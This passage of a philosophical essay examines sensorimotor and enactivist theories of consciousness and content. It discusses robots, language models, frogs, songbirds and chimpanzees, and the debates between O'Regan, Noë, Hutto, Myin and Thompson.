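| Bodiliness | Pressure changes when the fingers move | Yes, in any robot with sensors on moving parts |
| Insubordinateness | The sponge or the water can change the readings | Yes, in any robot that works in the real world |
| Grabbiness | A pin prick interrupts the robot's planning | Yes, in simple forms such as alarms that override other tasks |
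| Richness | The sponge has more detail than the robot has explored | The world provides the detail, but the sensors limit it |
| Use of the quality | The robot picks the sponge to wipe the plate | Yes |
| Higher-order access | The robot knows it could attend to the water instead | Partly: programs can describe their tasks and the alternatives |
| Self | The robot knows that it is the one washing up | Partly: programs can keep track of their own body and actions |

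The entries marked "partly" matter most because O'Regan uses access to distinguish a conscious robot from an unconscious one. He regards access as a matter of degree. Newborn babies and many animals have less of it than adult humans do, so he accepts that, on his definition, they don't consciously experience pain in the same way, if at all. He says we should therefore look elsewhere for reasons to give babies anaesthetics. The theory could also imply that an articulate robot is more conscious than a baby, which some people will take as a reason to drop the requirement of higher-order access.

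### Robots that learn their own contingencies

Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel do drop it. They reached this view through experiments with robots whose behaviour depends on what they have learned about their own sensorimotor contingencies. *A discrete computational model of sensorimotor contingencies for object perception* (Maye and Engel, 2011) uses a single model both to perceive objects and to control behaviour. The model is discrete, meaning that it sorts actions and sensations into separate categories, so the robot can learn which sensations tend to follow which actions.

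Knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies can help a robot move over different kinds of ground. According to Neuroscience News, Puppy, a robot dog built at the University of Zurich's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, adapts to slippery, viscous or rough ground by exploring the contingencies that arise as it moves.

For example, suppose a robot dog can trot or creep, and has learned how often its feet slip on each of two surfaces.

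| Gait | Slips on ice | Slips on carpet |
|---|---|---|
| Trot | 60% of strides | 10% of strides |
| Creep | 20% of strides | 10% of strides |

The dog doesn't know at first whether it is on ice or carpet, and the two are equally likely. If it slips while trotting, the probability of ice is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If it slips while creeping, the probability is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. A slip is therefore stronger evidence of ice when the dog is trotting, and a dog that recorded its sensations but not its movements would lose this information.

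After slipping once at a trot, the dog can also predict that it will slip on about 53% of further strides if it keeps trotting and about 19% if it creeps, so it slows down. On a new surface, it might trot for a stride or two to find out what it is standing on.

*The Sensorimotor Account of Sensory Consciousness* (2016) presents a family of experiments based on a model of this general kind and asks whether a robot controlled by knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies could be conscious in any form. Maye and Engel propose that consciousness starts when an agent uses this knowledge to make predictions without a stimulus prompting it, and uses those predictions to structure what it does next. In their proposal, consciousness requires no higher-order thoughts or representations.

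By this standard the dog in the example may already qualify, even though the calculations would take only a few lines of code. O'Regan would say that it feels nothing. He argues that if sensorimotor interaction can be conscious without higher-order access, we have no good way to exclude the immune system, plants and thermostats, which all interact with their surroundings in regular ways. Requiring more flexibility or complexity doesn't help, because nobody can say how much is enough or why it should produce feeling.

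Maye and Engel can partly answer this, because their criterion is more specific than complexity. A thermostat fails it because it makes no predictions and starts no actions itself. A driverless car that predicts the results of several possible turns and picks the safest may meet it, if the car has learned how its movements change what its sensors detect. Robot experiments can show that machines can learn and use sensorimotor contingencies, but not that this is enough for consciousness, since O'Regan could accept every result and still require higher-order access.

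### The ping-pong robot

The best-known objection to the theory's treatment of machines is that it attributes consciousness too readily. *Sensorimotor chauvinism?* (Clark and Toribio 2002), a commentary on O'Regan and Noë's 2001 article, described a robot that plays ping-pong. The robot uses visual input, learns its own sensorimotor contingencies, and applies this knowledge to simple goals, such as winning but not by too many points. Clark and Toribio pointed out that ping-pong robots already existed and argued that a good one would meet all of the theory's conditions. Yet it seems implausible that such a robot has even a modest visual experience. They suggested that the theory might explain how experiences get their particular contents without explaining why there are experiences at all.

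O'Regan and Noë agreed that the ping-pong robot is not conscious, but said their theory predicts this. The robot lacks the intentions, thoughts, concepts and language that would make it sensible to attribute experiences to it. Its movements also affect its sensors in much simpler ways than an animal's do. They wrote that if a robot mastered its sensorimotor contingencies and used this mastery to deal with the world thoughtfully and adaptably, we would have to say that it had at least primitive visual experiences, and the robot would agree.

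The robot's agreement is poor evidence, since engineers could program a much simpler machine to say the same. The appeal to simplicity is also in tension with O'Regan's later argument that complexity cannot explain feeling. His mature position relies on higher-order access, which excludes the ping-pong robot because it does not know that it could be attending to the crowd. But a critic can imagine a robot with that access and ask again whether it is conscious. The psychologist Klaus Oberauer made a similar argument about a robot that can drive a Porsche. He argued that if contingencies explained experience, we should be able to deduce from the robot's construction that it has a rich inner life. He remained agnostic, even about "a very graceful robot". Noë was still discussing the ping-pong robot in *Understanding action in perception* (2007), a reply to two critics of his book.

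O'Regan suspects that people resist the theory out of fear. Early in the twentieth century, he says, people felt threatened by the idea that life might be only chemistry, and now they want feeling to be something machines can't have. He may be right about some of them, but the motive does not affect Oberauer's argument, since someone who welcomed the idea of conscious robots could make it too.

Clark and Toribio's title refers to a different worry, that the theory is too strict. If every difference in contingencies changes experience, then a being whose eyes jumped slightly faster than ours would see the world differently, which seems unlikely. O'Regan and Noë replied that the answer depends on how finely one describes the contingencies. At a coarse level, a blind person using a camera and vibrators on the skin has a kind of vision, but bodily differences also change the experience. By the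 same reasoning, a robot with cameras could see, though not exactly as we do. For example, the yellowish pigment at the centre of the human retina absorbs some blue light, so our eyes respond differently to a blue object when we glance away from it. A robot whose camera responded evenly across the whole image would lack that contingency, and its experience of blue would presumably differ a little from ours.

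An engineer trying to build a conscious robot would want to know which sensorimotor laws to copy. The philosopher Ned Block doubts that O'Regan can answer without assuming the conscious qualities he wants to explain. Block cites an experiment by Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy in which people reached for rectangular blocks placed between 5 and 70 degrees away from where they were looking. Their grip was about equally accurate at every angle, although conscious discrimination at 70 degrees is only about a tenth as good as at 5. Some laws of visually guided action therefore seem not to affect how things look. O'Regan replies that all the laws count, provided that the brain is tuned to them and they affect behaviour. He says that being able to grasp things accurately at the edge of vision is part of what seeing there is like.

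This avoids having to choose laws by how they feel, but it makes the engineer's task harder. A robot would share our experience of red only to the extent that it was tuned to everything about red surfaces that affects our behaviour.

### Whether the robot would care

O'Regan uses "feel" for sensations such as redness or softness, not for emotions. A robot built to his recipe might therefore feel the softness of a sponge without liking or disliking it. If human perception always involves some interest in what one perceives, the recipe omits part of human perception.

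Matt Bower and Shaun Gallagher made a related objection in 2013. They argued that someone who perceived a situation only through its sensorimotor contingencies would perceive it almost impersonally, as anyone with the standard skills would. But people have a stake in what they see, which affects how they see it.

Degenaar and O'Regan reply that perceptual engagement already expresses a perceiver's interests. In one experiment, people counting passes in a basketball game often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the players. So two people with identical skills can perceive the same scene very differently, depending on what concerns them at the time. Degenaar and O'Regan extend this to perceiving other people's moods. If you know a friend well, you know what would make her smile, and part of seeing that she is sad may be sensing how she would respond to you.

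They admit that you could know all this and not care about her, so they suggest adding tendencies to act. When you are thirsty, your experience of a glass of water includes an inclination to pick it up and drink. Your experience of a friend's sadness may likewise include an inclination to comfort her. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond the original theory. Seeing a straight line requires you to grasp what would happen if you moved your eyes along it, but nobody feels an urge to do so.

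Engineers can easily build tendencies to act into a robot. A robot vacuum cleaner that heads for its charger when the battery runs low treats the charger differently from a chair. Either this tendency is a very small amount of affect, or affect requires something more. Degenaar and O'Regan could require more varied tendencies, accompanied by higher-order access, but that would again leave open why the result should feel good or bad.

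Their reply also leaves out emotion, hunger and pain, which they exclude from their definition of perceptual consciousness. They argue only that sensorimotor theorists can account for the affective side of perceiving. But O'Regan's original question included why pain hurts. The grabbiness of a pin prick explains why it demands attention but not why it hurts, since a sudden trumpet blast also demands attention and some people enjoy the sound.

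O'Regan argues against adding a separate emotional system because, if feeling came from a brain mechanism for drives or arousal, we would still have to explain why that mechanism felt like anything. Degenaar and O'Regan also point out that autopoietic enactivists must argue for, and not simply assume, the claim that caring requires a living body. These replies shift some of the burden of proof to their opponents, but they don't explain what makes pain unpleasant.

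### Language models and learned robots

A text-only language model has no sensors or limbs. O'Regan remarks that a person can learn from a book that sponges are soft, and the model has learned everything it knows about softness from writing. It can explain what happens when someone presses a sponge, but it has never been able to press one. On the sensorimotor theory, it might have access to the fact that sponges are soft but not to the feeling of softness.

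Block observed that the sensorimotor contingencies of someone who was paralysed and almost completely blind would be simple enough to program into a laptop, although the laptop would surely not see. O'Regan and Noë replied that the program would not give the laptop practical mastery, and that it was difficult to see how a machine without a body could have such mastery.

One objection to the theory is that people have experiences without moving. In *Sins of omission and commission*, O'Brien and Opie (2001) took dreams and hallucinations as evidence that brain activity is sometimes enough for experience. In his comments with Arrabales, O'Regan repeats that action need only be potential. On this view, a paralysed patient can have sensations if they assume, even wrongly, that moving would change their sensory input as it once did.

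This doesn't apply to the language model. The patient expects sensations to change in certain ways, but the model has no sensations, only descriptions of how people's sensations change.

A defender of the model might say that text is its sense. The words it writes become part of what it reads next, which resembles bodiliness, and a user can send something unexpected, which resembles insubordinateness. This reply is harder to dismiss because Degenaar and O'Regan say that theorists can define contingencies at any level of abstraction. If knowing how to make a friend smile counts, knowing which answer will make a user say thank you might count too. But their definition limits this reply by tying contingencies to bodily movement and sensory stimulation. Grabbiness is a further obstacle, since in an ordinary chat a new message waits for the model's next turn instead of interrupting its processing.

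The theory has much less bearing on whether a language model thinks than on whether it feels. O'Regan explicitly allows for cognition without action, and compares it to the way computers process symbols. A sensorimotor theorist could therefore hold that a language model thinks but feels nothing.

A robot run by a learned model has a body, so the objection from missing sensors does not apply. Nor does it matter that the robot acquired its skills through training, since Degenaar and O'Regan argue that whether an agent is conscious depends on what it can do now, whether its capacities were designed or developed over time. They imagine a battery-powered robot that walks, talks, shows signs of emotion and even writes papers about the mystery of its own consciousness, but does not produce or repair itself. If such a robot is possible, they say, sensorimotor enactivists should regard it as conscious.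 The robot in the market example, with the ripe fruit and falling melon, would qualify on the same grounds if it also had the right kind of access to what it was doing.

Real robots may not have that access even when they talk as if they did. Suppose one learned model controls the hand, a separate language model produces the speech, and only a short label such as "soft object" passes between them. The language model can still say that the sponge feels pleasantly soft and add that it could be listening to the television instead. O'Regan thought a robot would need to give evidence of this wider awareness to seem conscious, but a model trained on human writing can produce such sentences whether or not they correspond to anything in the hand.

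Engineers could check by switching off the television, moving the sponge to the other hand or pressing a different finger, without telling the language model, and seeing whether its reports changed accordingly. They could also hide a pin in the sponge. If the robot's hand jerked back while it went on talking about the dishes, the theory would give no reason to think the robot had felt the prick.

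## Radical enactivism: minds without content

Hutto and Myin hold that animals without language, and people much of the time, act intelligently and deal with particular things around them without being in any state that has content. They defended this view in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and developed it in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017). Someone in a contentful state takes things "to be a certain way such that they might not be so". A belief that the shop is open has content, because the shop may be shut. The sentence "the sponge feels soft" has content too, because it can be false. If the robot's hand jerks back from a hidden pin, the movement has no content, because it can be late or clumsy but not false.

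### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin are naturalists, who want to explain the mind using only what the sciences already recognise, and they ask how a naturalist could explain content. Most attempts start from information. Scientists can use "information" to mean that two things vary together in a lawful way, which doesn't assume a mind. Froese (2014), in a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, illustrates this with tree rings. A tree in a temperate forest usually adds one ring a year, so the number of rings varies with the tree's age, and anyone who knows this can work out the age from the rings.

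Covariance of this kind has no content. If a drought interrupts growth one summer and the tree adds two rings that year, it will have 81 rings after 80 years. A forester who counts them and concludes that the tree is 81 has made a mistake, but the tree hasn't, because nothing in the wood amounts to a claim about years. The rings still match the number of times that growth stopped and restarted. Covariance also runs in both directions, so the tree's age varies with its rings, yet nobody thinks that the age represents the rings.

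The hard problem of content is Hutto and Myin's name for the task of explaining how covariance could give rise to truth and falsity. They think talk of brains "processing information" hides this problem by making information sound like a substance. They borrow the philosopher C. G. Timpson's warning against picturing the transmission of information as like transporting potatoes or butter. On their account, brain activity varies with features of the world and helps the organism respond to them. The brain is sensitive to information but does not pick it up, store it or pass it on.

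### The frog and the fly

Many philosophers have tried to solve the problem by adding biological function. Tree rings aren't for anything, but frogs have the visual system they do partly because it helped earlier frogs catch flies. Catching flies is its selected-effect function, the past effect that explains why natural selection retained it. A mechanism with a function can fail to perform it, which provides a standard that covariance lacks. Teleosemantic theories, of which Ruth Millikan's is the best known, use that standard to explain content. On a simple version, a state in the frog represents a fly if its function is to guide the frog's tongue when a fly is there.

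Hutto and Myin regard these as the best naturalistic theories of content available, but reject them. Their favourite example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at small dark things that move. Does the frog's state represent a fly, a small dark moving thing, or food? Suppose one of the frog's ancestors snapped 100 times in a season and caught 90 harmless flies, 4 poisonous flies, 2 edible beetles and 4 flakes of drifting ash.

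| What the frog's state might mean | Times correct | Times wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Small dark moving thing" | 100 | 0 |
| "Fly" | 94 | 6 |
| "Food" | 92 | 8 |

Whichever row we choose, the frog got 92 meals and passed on the same tendency to snap, so its evolutionary success gives us no reason to prefer one row to another. Fodor wrote that what matters to Darwin is the number of flies you eat, "not what description you eat them under".

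One could answer that the state means all these things together. Goode and Griffiths argued in 1995 that the descriptions complement one another, so the frog's state would mean something like "small, dark, moving, nutritious fly". In the example, that content would be correct 90 times. Hutto and Myin are willing to suppose that some such method works. They have to be, because doubt about what a state means does not show that it means nothing, just as a vague word still has a meaning.

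Their more basic objection is that the content would explain nothing. We can explain why frogs snap by how the frog's state varies with small dark moving things and by the history in which snapping at them got frogs food. Adding that the state also has the content "fly" doesn't help us predict or explain any more snaps.

They also argue that functions set the wrong kind of standard. "Biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy", they write. A possible example is a nervous rabbit that bolts at every rustle, though only one in 100 is a fox. If its alarm meant "fox", it would be false 99 times out of 100, even though the alarm was doing what natural selection shaped it to do. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that the alarm has helped rabbits only when there was a fox, so those occasions fix its meaning. This may well give the alarm a meaning, but Hutto and Myin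 could still ask what that meaning explains. Miłkowski dismisses their challenge, saying that naturalists solved the hard problem several decades ago and that the 2013 book is out of date.

### Teleosemiotics

Hutto and Myin reject teleosemantics as an explanation of meaning but keep most of the theory in their own account, teleosemiotics. For example, earlier frogs had a mechanism that made them snap at small dark moving things. Because these were usually flies, the frogs ate well and left descendants with the same mechanism. A frog's snap today is therefore directed at flies, in the sense that catching flies explains why frogs still snap. The frog can miss its target, but it does not describe the target to itself. Mann (2021) quotes the claim that basic minds "target, but do not contentfully represent, specific objects and states of affairs".

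Philosophers call the directedness of minds at things intentionality, and Hutto and Myin call this primitive form of it "ur-intentionality". They take "evolution" broadly enough to include an individual's development and learning, so ur-intentionality isn't limited to what an animal inherits. This will matter for machines that acquire functions in training. Hutto and Myin also allow that things can look or feel a certain way to a creature with a basic mind. They argue that an organism can adapt flexibly to its situation without representing it, so such a creature is not a bundle of reflexes.

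The frog is a problem for this account too. When it snaps at a fly, its target is clear, because a target is the thing itself, under no description, and the fly, the small dark moving thing and the food are the same object. But when it snaps at a flake of ash, whether it has missed depends on whether frogs target flies or small dark moving things. The columns of the table could just as well be headed "hit" and "miss". A reader commenting on one of Hutto and Myin's blog posts about the 2017 book made a related complaint, that bare directedness would be as open to reinterpretation as content. Hutto and Myin can tolerate more vagueness than a theorist of meaning can, but they can't hold the frog's indeterminacy against teleosemantics while treating the frog's targets as settled.

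### A song learned before it is sung

Frogs are a convenient example for Hutto and Myin because a frog can snap without making any comparison. The neuroscientist Eric Thomson, commenting on another of their posts, offered a harder example. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go for months without singing. Its first attempts are poor, and it improves by listening to itself. A bird that was already deaf when it began practising never gets the song right. In a brain region crucial for this learning, some neurons respond to a recording of the adult's song while the bird is silent. Thomson concluded that the brain stores a representation of the song, which can be more or less accurate, like a map of New York, and calculates how far the bird's own singing departs from it.

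Myin replied that listening to the adult changes the young bird's brain, and that the changed brain later affects how its singing develops. In his view, this requires a correspondence between brain and song but no stored description of the song. He called this "specificity without specification", a phrase from Ludger van Dijk. Thomson answered that a systematic correspondence of this kind is information, and that it is also a representation when the bird has the function of using it to steer its behaviour.

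The two men agree about how the birds behave. If the adult sings a note at 4,000 hertz and the young bird sings it at 3,400, something in the young bird has to respond to the 600-hertz difference and reduce it. Myin can describe this as one physical state altering another. But the difference measures how badly the bird is copying the song, and the bird's own brain uses it, whereas only an onlooker keeps track of the frog's misses. It is natural to call what the bird has stored "more or less accurate", so the case against content is weaker here than it was with the frog. Hutto and Myin can still insist that missing a target by a wide margin is different from saying something false.

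### How content arrives

Hutto and Myin accept that people say things that are false. They think that content began with social practices and that each child acquires it by joining them. Creatures with basic minds can already target one another. They copy each other, follow each other's attention and adjust to each other's moods, all without content. Some of them then develop public symbols, and eventually what Hutto and Myin call claim-making practices, in which people represent things as being a certain way "independently of what might be said about them".

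Suppose one forager tells another that the berries by the river are ripe. The second walks there, finds them green and comes back to complain. The first can't defend herself by saying that she often makes that sound when she is hungry, because both judge her words by whether the berries are ripe. No such standard applied to the tree rings and frogs.

The explanation would be circular if people needed contentful thoughts to take part in such practices. Hutto and Myin avoid the circle by holding that basic minds are enough to get started. Other critics, including the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, argue that if the hard problem defeats biological theories of content, it must defeat the social theory as well. Hutto and Myin reply that they can draw on more sciences than their rivals, such as anthropology and developmental psychology. Drawing on more sciences does not by itself answer the objection.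 If everyone in the foragers' band called green berries ripe, nobody would complain, and yet they would all be wrong. Hutto and Myin have to explain how people who correct one another come to be right or wrong about the berries, and not merely in agreement or disagreement with the band. Thompson (2018), in a review of *Evolving Enactivism*, says that they offer "a proposal for an account" and never explain how symbol systems could arise among creatures without contentful thoughts.

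Hutto and Myin have also had to defend their division between two sorts of mind. Critics such as Richard Menary objected that it conflicts with the continuity of evolution, and they answered in 2017 that their story has "kinks" but no fundamental breaks. Moyal-Sharrock, in *From Deed to Word*, objects even to a kink, arguing that claim-making is a further extension of action, so minds capable of it need not be treated as different in kind. Carl Sachs, a philosopher who defends a similar division, reports Mark Lance's worry that his version makes seeing and judging resemble chessboxing, in which competitors alternate between playing chess and hitting each other. If seeing has no content and judging does, then someone who sees that the bus is coming would seem to be doing two separate things, although it feels like doing one.

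Memory is also an awkward case for radical enactivism. In *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, Neumann (2026) argues that human memory sets us apart from behaviour-based robots, which can function without representing the world. Hutto and Myin accept that people who tell the story of their past represent it, but they also describe a more basic way of remembering events, in which a person re-enacts an experience and the result is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Yet someone who remembers leaving their keys on the table and then finds them in a coat pocket seems to have misremembered, whether or not they told anyone. Hutto and Myin could say that this person learned long ago to make claims about the past and now can't help doing so. It is less clear what they should say about a dog that digs for a bone in the wrong place.

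### "Mastery" and "sense-making"

Hutto and Myin think that other enactivists have reintroduced content. They object that O'Regan and Noë, in the sensorimotor strand, describe perceivers, or their brains, as "making assumptions, predictions, and judgments". These can be true or false, so mastery starts to look like knowledge of propositions rather than a practical skill. Froese agrees, and points out that cognitivists have already recast the sensorimotor theory as a theory about the brain's predictions. He recommends versions based on dynamical systems, such as Buhrmann and colleagues' equations, in which a perceiver's habits replace assumptions.

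Noë does not accept that his view needs rescuing. In *The enactive approach: a briefer statement* (2021), he insists that knowledge, rather than the mere existence of sensorimotor laws, explains perception. He describes this knowledge as a practical ability that animals without language can have. He adds that even understanding a proposition takes practical ability, so not all skill can be reduced to knowledge of propositions. This fairly answers the charge that mastery must be propositional, but a cognitivist could still model the skill as a set of rules, which was Hutto and Myin's worry.

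They object when autopoietic enactivists say that bacteria make sense of their surroundings. Making sense of sugar sounds like interpreting it, and they deny that the simplest living things interpret anything. They write that it "only breeds confusion" to use words like "meaning" for "the cognitive antics of bacteria". They prefer the phrase "informationally sensitive responses to natural signs", and they believe Thompson could adopt it without losing anything of substance.

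Thompson says he would lose a great deal. For phenomenologists, the content of an experience includes how its object appears to someone, given their skills and concerns. A chair looks different to a tired person than to one who needs to reach a high shelf. He thinks this sort of content can be subject to norms without being a representation, and that Hutto and Myin have accepted their opponents' definition of "content" by tying it to truth and accuracy. Some of this dispute is verbal, since Hutto and Myin also say that things can look a certain way to a basic mind. The rest is about whether covariance and biological function are all we need to understand basic minds, as they hold. Neither seems to explain what the chair is like for the tired person.

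### Organisms and their interests

Froese welcomes Hutto and Myin's attack on representation and asks what will replace it. They describe a basic mind as an organism's skilful way of pursuing its interests. Froese asks, "What constitutes an organism? An interest? A skill? An interaction?" He finds no answers in their 2013 book, although autopoietic enactivists have worked on these questions for years. He also objects that past natural selection cannot explain how an organism manages to respond now.

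The last objection is the easiest to meet. Hutto and Myin say that evolutionary history explains why an animal behaves as it does, and they leave how it does so to the study of brains, bodies and surroundings. They have more difficulty explaining an animal's interests. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. The journey is a complete success if a salmon's interests are whatever its evolved functions serve, but a disaster if its interests lie in maintaining itself, as autopoietic enactivists hold. Hutto and Myin write as though the animal itself has interests, but their theory accounts only for the functions of its traits.

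Froese makes a similar point about Hutto and Myin's "Equal Partner Principle", according to which the brain's contribution to basic mental activity has no priority over the environment's. He says that people perceive the world from where their bodies are and never perceive their bodies from the world's point of view. Autopoietic enactivists explain this asymmetry by pointing out that the organism builds itself, but Hutto and Myin would need their own explanation.

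### How the world shows up

Noë objects that Hutto and Myin leave out presence, the fact that the world shows up for us. He criticizes their remark that organisms are "set up to be set off" by things around them, which he thinks treats organisms as robots. Hutto and Myin say that perceptual experience is neither true nor false. Noë argues that, if so, an animal's experiences make no contact with how things are, and it cannot look to find out where the nuts are hidden.

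Noë also finds a gap in Hutto and Myin's reasoning. They argue that the brain contains no structures that represent the sunset, and conclude that a basic experience of the sunset has no content. This follows only if an experience must concern the sunset through something in the head that represents it, an assumption enactivists are supposed to reject. Noë has identified a weakness in some passages of the 2013 book, but the hard problem of content does not depend on them. Hutto and Myin can ask what makes any state of the whole animal true or false, just as easily as they can ask this about its brain.

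Noë answers that the question is badly posed. He doubts that even language is fundamentally a system for representing facts, and he says that there is no hard problem of content. He also rejects the picture of a human mind as an animal mind with language built on top. A monkey and a person looking at the same book may have very similar visual systems, but on his view the person's experience is not the monkey's with culture added, because culture changes even basic human perception. Hutto and Myin could agree that culture changes perception a great deal, but they would still have to explain how practices that involve content can so thoroughly alter perception that has none.

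### The chimpanzee and the branch

Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, looks for a position between the two camps. Kee agrees with Hutto and Myin about bacteria. Biologists may need to say that sugar is good for a bacterium, which is more than chemistry tells them. But chemists may also need concepts that physicists lack, and nobody infers from this that a molecule has a point of view. Kee therefore proposes reserving the idea of sense-making for sentient creatures, without trying to say exactly which animals are sentient.

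The case for keeping it comes from Tschego, a chimpanzee whom the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied early in the twentieth century. Tschego wanted a banana that lay out of reach beyond a grille. After many failures she sat down quietly. Her eyes wandered to a small tree she had left behind her, and she suddenly broke off a branch and pulled the banana in. For Kee, Tschego didn't just respond to the branch but came to see it differently, as something to reach with, and this makes her a maker of meaning although she had no language. An animal that is merely "set up to be set off" does not change how it is set up to respond.

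Tschego is a much better example of sense-making than a bacterium. Hutto and Myin can appeal to what she had learned about sticks and reaching, but they then have to explain why she found the solution when she did, after so many failures. Kee's description of the branch as taking on a new meaning for her fits what happened well, but it does not explain how it happened or why it happened then.

### Whether a basic mind has to be alive

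Commentators disagree about how closely Hutto and Myin tie mind to life. Ward and colleagues say that radical enactivism avoids strong life-mind continuity, the thesis that minds have an enriched form of the organisation basic to life. But Oest, in *Life–Mind Continuity*, says that radical and autopoietic enactivism both embrace life-mind continuity as a central feature. Oest also discusses Peter Godfrey-Smith's weak thesis that anything with a mind is alive but some living things may have no mind.

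Hutto and Myin's words support neither thesis. They write that basic forms of cognition are "best modelled on activities of living systems", and they apply their account equally to "bacteria, plants, non-human animals or us". When they deny that basic minds are mere reflex mechanisms, they point to "living, adaptive agents that are not slavish responders". Living things are plainly their model, but Hutto and Myin do not say in these passages that a mind must be alive, or that it inherits its organisation from life. In the 2013 book, discussing robots of the kind that Brooks built, such as Herbert, they refer to the "intelligence and cognition of these artificial and natural agents". That is hard to reconcile with even the weak thesis.

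Hutto (2011), in *Philosophy of mind's new lease on life*, gave reasons for "wanting to go Thompson's way", but the similarity he stressed was between teleosemiotics and Thompson's account of basic minds without representation. Froese, reviewing the 2013 book, found Hutto and Myin "clearly hesitant" to join the enactivists who equate the problem of mind with the problem of life.

Hutto and Myin do defend a continuity between simpler minds and more complex ones. Replying to Moyal-Sharrock, Myin and Jasper van den Herik wrote that new cognitive capacities can be "categorically different from what was available before", as long as no inexplicable jump produced them. Oest describes this as continuity in how capacities develop and discontinuity in how they function. Ward and colleagues are therefore right about the strong thesis, and Oest's classification is accurate only in the loose sense that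 Hutto and Myin begin with living creatures. They require a basic mind to have a suitable history of selection or learning, and a thing could have such a history without having a metabolism.

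## Whether perception needs a living subject

Autopoietic and sensorimotor enactivists have debated whether something that does not maintain itself can perceive. Much of the debate concerns a guided missile. O'Regan and Noë wrote in 2001 that a missile's guidance system "knows all about" the ways its input can change as it tracks an aeroplane. Thompson objected that the missile knows nothing, because there is nobody in it for the aeroplane to appear to. Neither side thinks the missile has experiences, but they disagree about what it lacks, and a machine with far more skills might still lack the same thing.

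### The missing subject

Thompson published the objection in 2005 and repeated it in *Mind in Life*. It has five steps:

1. On the sensorimotor theory, to perceive is to use practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies.
2. Knowledge belongs to a knower, a self or agent who has it.
3. Only an autonomous system is a self or agent.
4. A missile guidance system is not autonomous.
5. So the missile has no sensorimotor knowledge of its own, and it perceives nothing.

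The first step comes from his opponents. The fourth is hard to deny, because the guidance system does not build or repair itself, and a missile that works as intended destroys itself.

To support the third step, Thompson returns to the bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its loop of sensing and moving helps maintain the bacterium, so the loop expresses the bacterium's point of view. In an animal, the nervous system connects the senses to the muscles and so unites a large body into one moving thing, which "meets the environment on its own sensorimotor terms". The missile also has a loop, but that loop does not maintain anything. The missile's knowledge is therefore "merely attributed to the system by the observer", much as someone might say that a lock knows its key. This argument explains why an autonomous system might count as a self, but it does not show that only autonomous systems could.

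The objection does not apply equally to every sensorimotor theorist. Hurley and Noë distinguished two questions, why seeing differs from hearing and why there is any experience at all. They used sensorimotor contingencies to answer only the first, and took it for granted that someone was having the experiences. O'Regan, Noë and Myin tried to answer both. They pointed out that an experience seems to be going on in me now and to force itself on me from outside, and they explained these features by bodiliness and grabbiness. Thompson noticed that these descriptions already contain the word "me". Myin and O'Regan had an account of this too. They said that when someone is conscious of a thing, she puts all her resources into dealing with it, and this makes it her project. Thompson thought this explains how the red of a carpet becomes available to her, but not how the seeing comes to feel like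 hers.

Thompson illustrates the difference with picking up a bottle. Your attention is on the bottle, but you also feel the grasping as your own, without having to check whose it is. Phenomenologists call this pre-reflective self-awareness, and Thompson thinks a theory of perception must include both it and autonomy. He also argues that things always appear from a particular position, and therefore only to something with a body. A teacup, for example, appears within reach or beyond it. But a robot's camera also has a position, and a cup can be within reach of the robot's arm, so this argument shows at most that a perceiver needs a body, not that the body must be alive.

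A related dispute is about whether you can hear a noise before you notice it. Suppose a drill is running outside while you are deep in conversation, and you suddenly notice it. O'Regan and Noë say you did not hear the drill before then, because you made no use of the sound. Thompson says you did, because the noise was already affecting you and pulling at your attention. If he is right, people experience more than they attend to. The example can't settle the dispute, because your impression of having heard the drill all along might form only when you notice it.

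### Capacities instead of life

Degenaar and O'Regan attribute the missile's lack of experience to how little it can do. They say that it has a sensing capacity, because it responds appropriately to how its input changes with its movements. A perceptual capacity is a sensing capacity that belongs to a perceiver, who can use it in many situations and express it in many ways. Someone who sees the colour of an aeroplane can point to it or name it, while the missile can only steer. Full consciousness also requires using the capacity in thinking, planning or talking, as O'Regan and Noë had described.

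They compare consciousness to intelligence. A machine with just one ability does not act intelligently, but it may only need more abilities and more flexible ways of using them, rather than some special capacity for intelligence. Similarly, a machine that perceives nothing may need more perceptual skills rather than a metabolism.

This reply has the gap Thompson would look for, because Degenaar and O'Regan define perceptual capacities by referring to a perceiver but acknowledge that they have not fully defined what a perceiver is. If a perceiver is just something with a wide enough range of skills, they still need to say how wide is enough. O'Regan, who denies that complexity explains feeling, could appeal to higher-order access instead, but then the breadth of the missile's skills would no longer be the main problem.

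The rest of their case concerns autonomy, self-awareness and affect, which might seem to require life. In each case they argue that a living organisation may enable perception without constituting it.

An agent's autonomy affects what it gets used to. If you only ever judged the speed of moving objects while following them with your eyes, you would probably judge it badly when your eyes were still. Likewise, a creature's need for food affects how it moves, and therefore which sensorimotor contingencies it becomes skilled at. Degenaar and O'Regan therefore accept that explaining how a living perceiver acquired its skills may require understanding how it stays alive, but they deny that staying alive is part of what perceiving is.

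They also reject the idea that a perceiver must have set its own terms for dealing with the world. On their view, only its present abilities count, so even a person who came into existence by accident a minute ago could have vivid experiences. Similarly, if a drug stopped an animal from developing new ways of perceiving or behaving, but it still responded to its surroundings, we would have little reason to say that it experienced nothing. This is a good argument against requiring perceivers to be able to learn. But the drugged animal still breathes, repairs its tissues and retreats from danger, so it is still autonomous and adaptive in the sense that matters to Thompson.

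On self-awareness, Degenaar and O'Regan reply that the aim was to explain the experience of colours, not the experience of being someone who experiences colours. This reply is slightly hasty, because Thompson means that the seeing is already the perceiver's own, not that people think about their bodies whenever they see red. Degenaar and O'Regan's better answer is that self-awareness might itself consist of sensorimotor skills. They cite the philosopher Julian Kiverstein, who suggested in 2007 that a first-person point of view depends on sensorimotor know-how, and that this know-how need not depend on biological "wetware". They use his suggestion, without defending it, to show that autopoietic enactivists cannot simply assume that self-awareness requires a self-producing body.

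Degenaar and O'Regan make the same point about affect, which they try to explain through a perceiver's interests and tendencies to act. They conclude that the sensorimotor view should be the default because it includes fewer ingredients. That is a fair way to assign the burden of proof, provided those ingredients account for the perceiver.

### Two imagined systems

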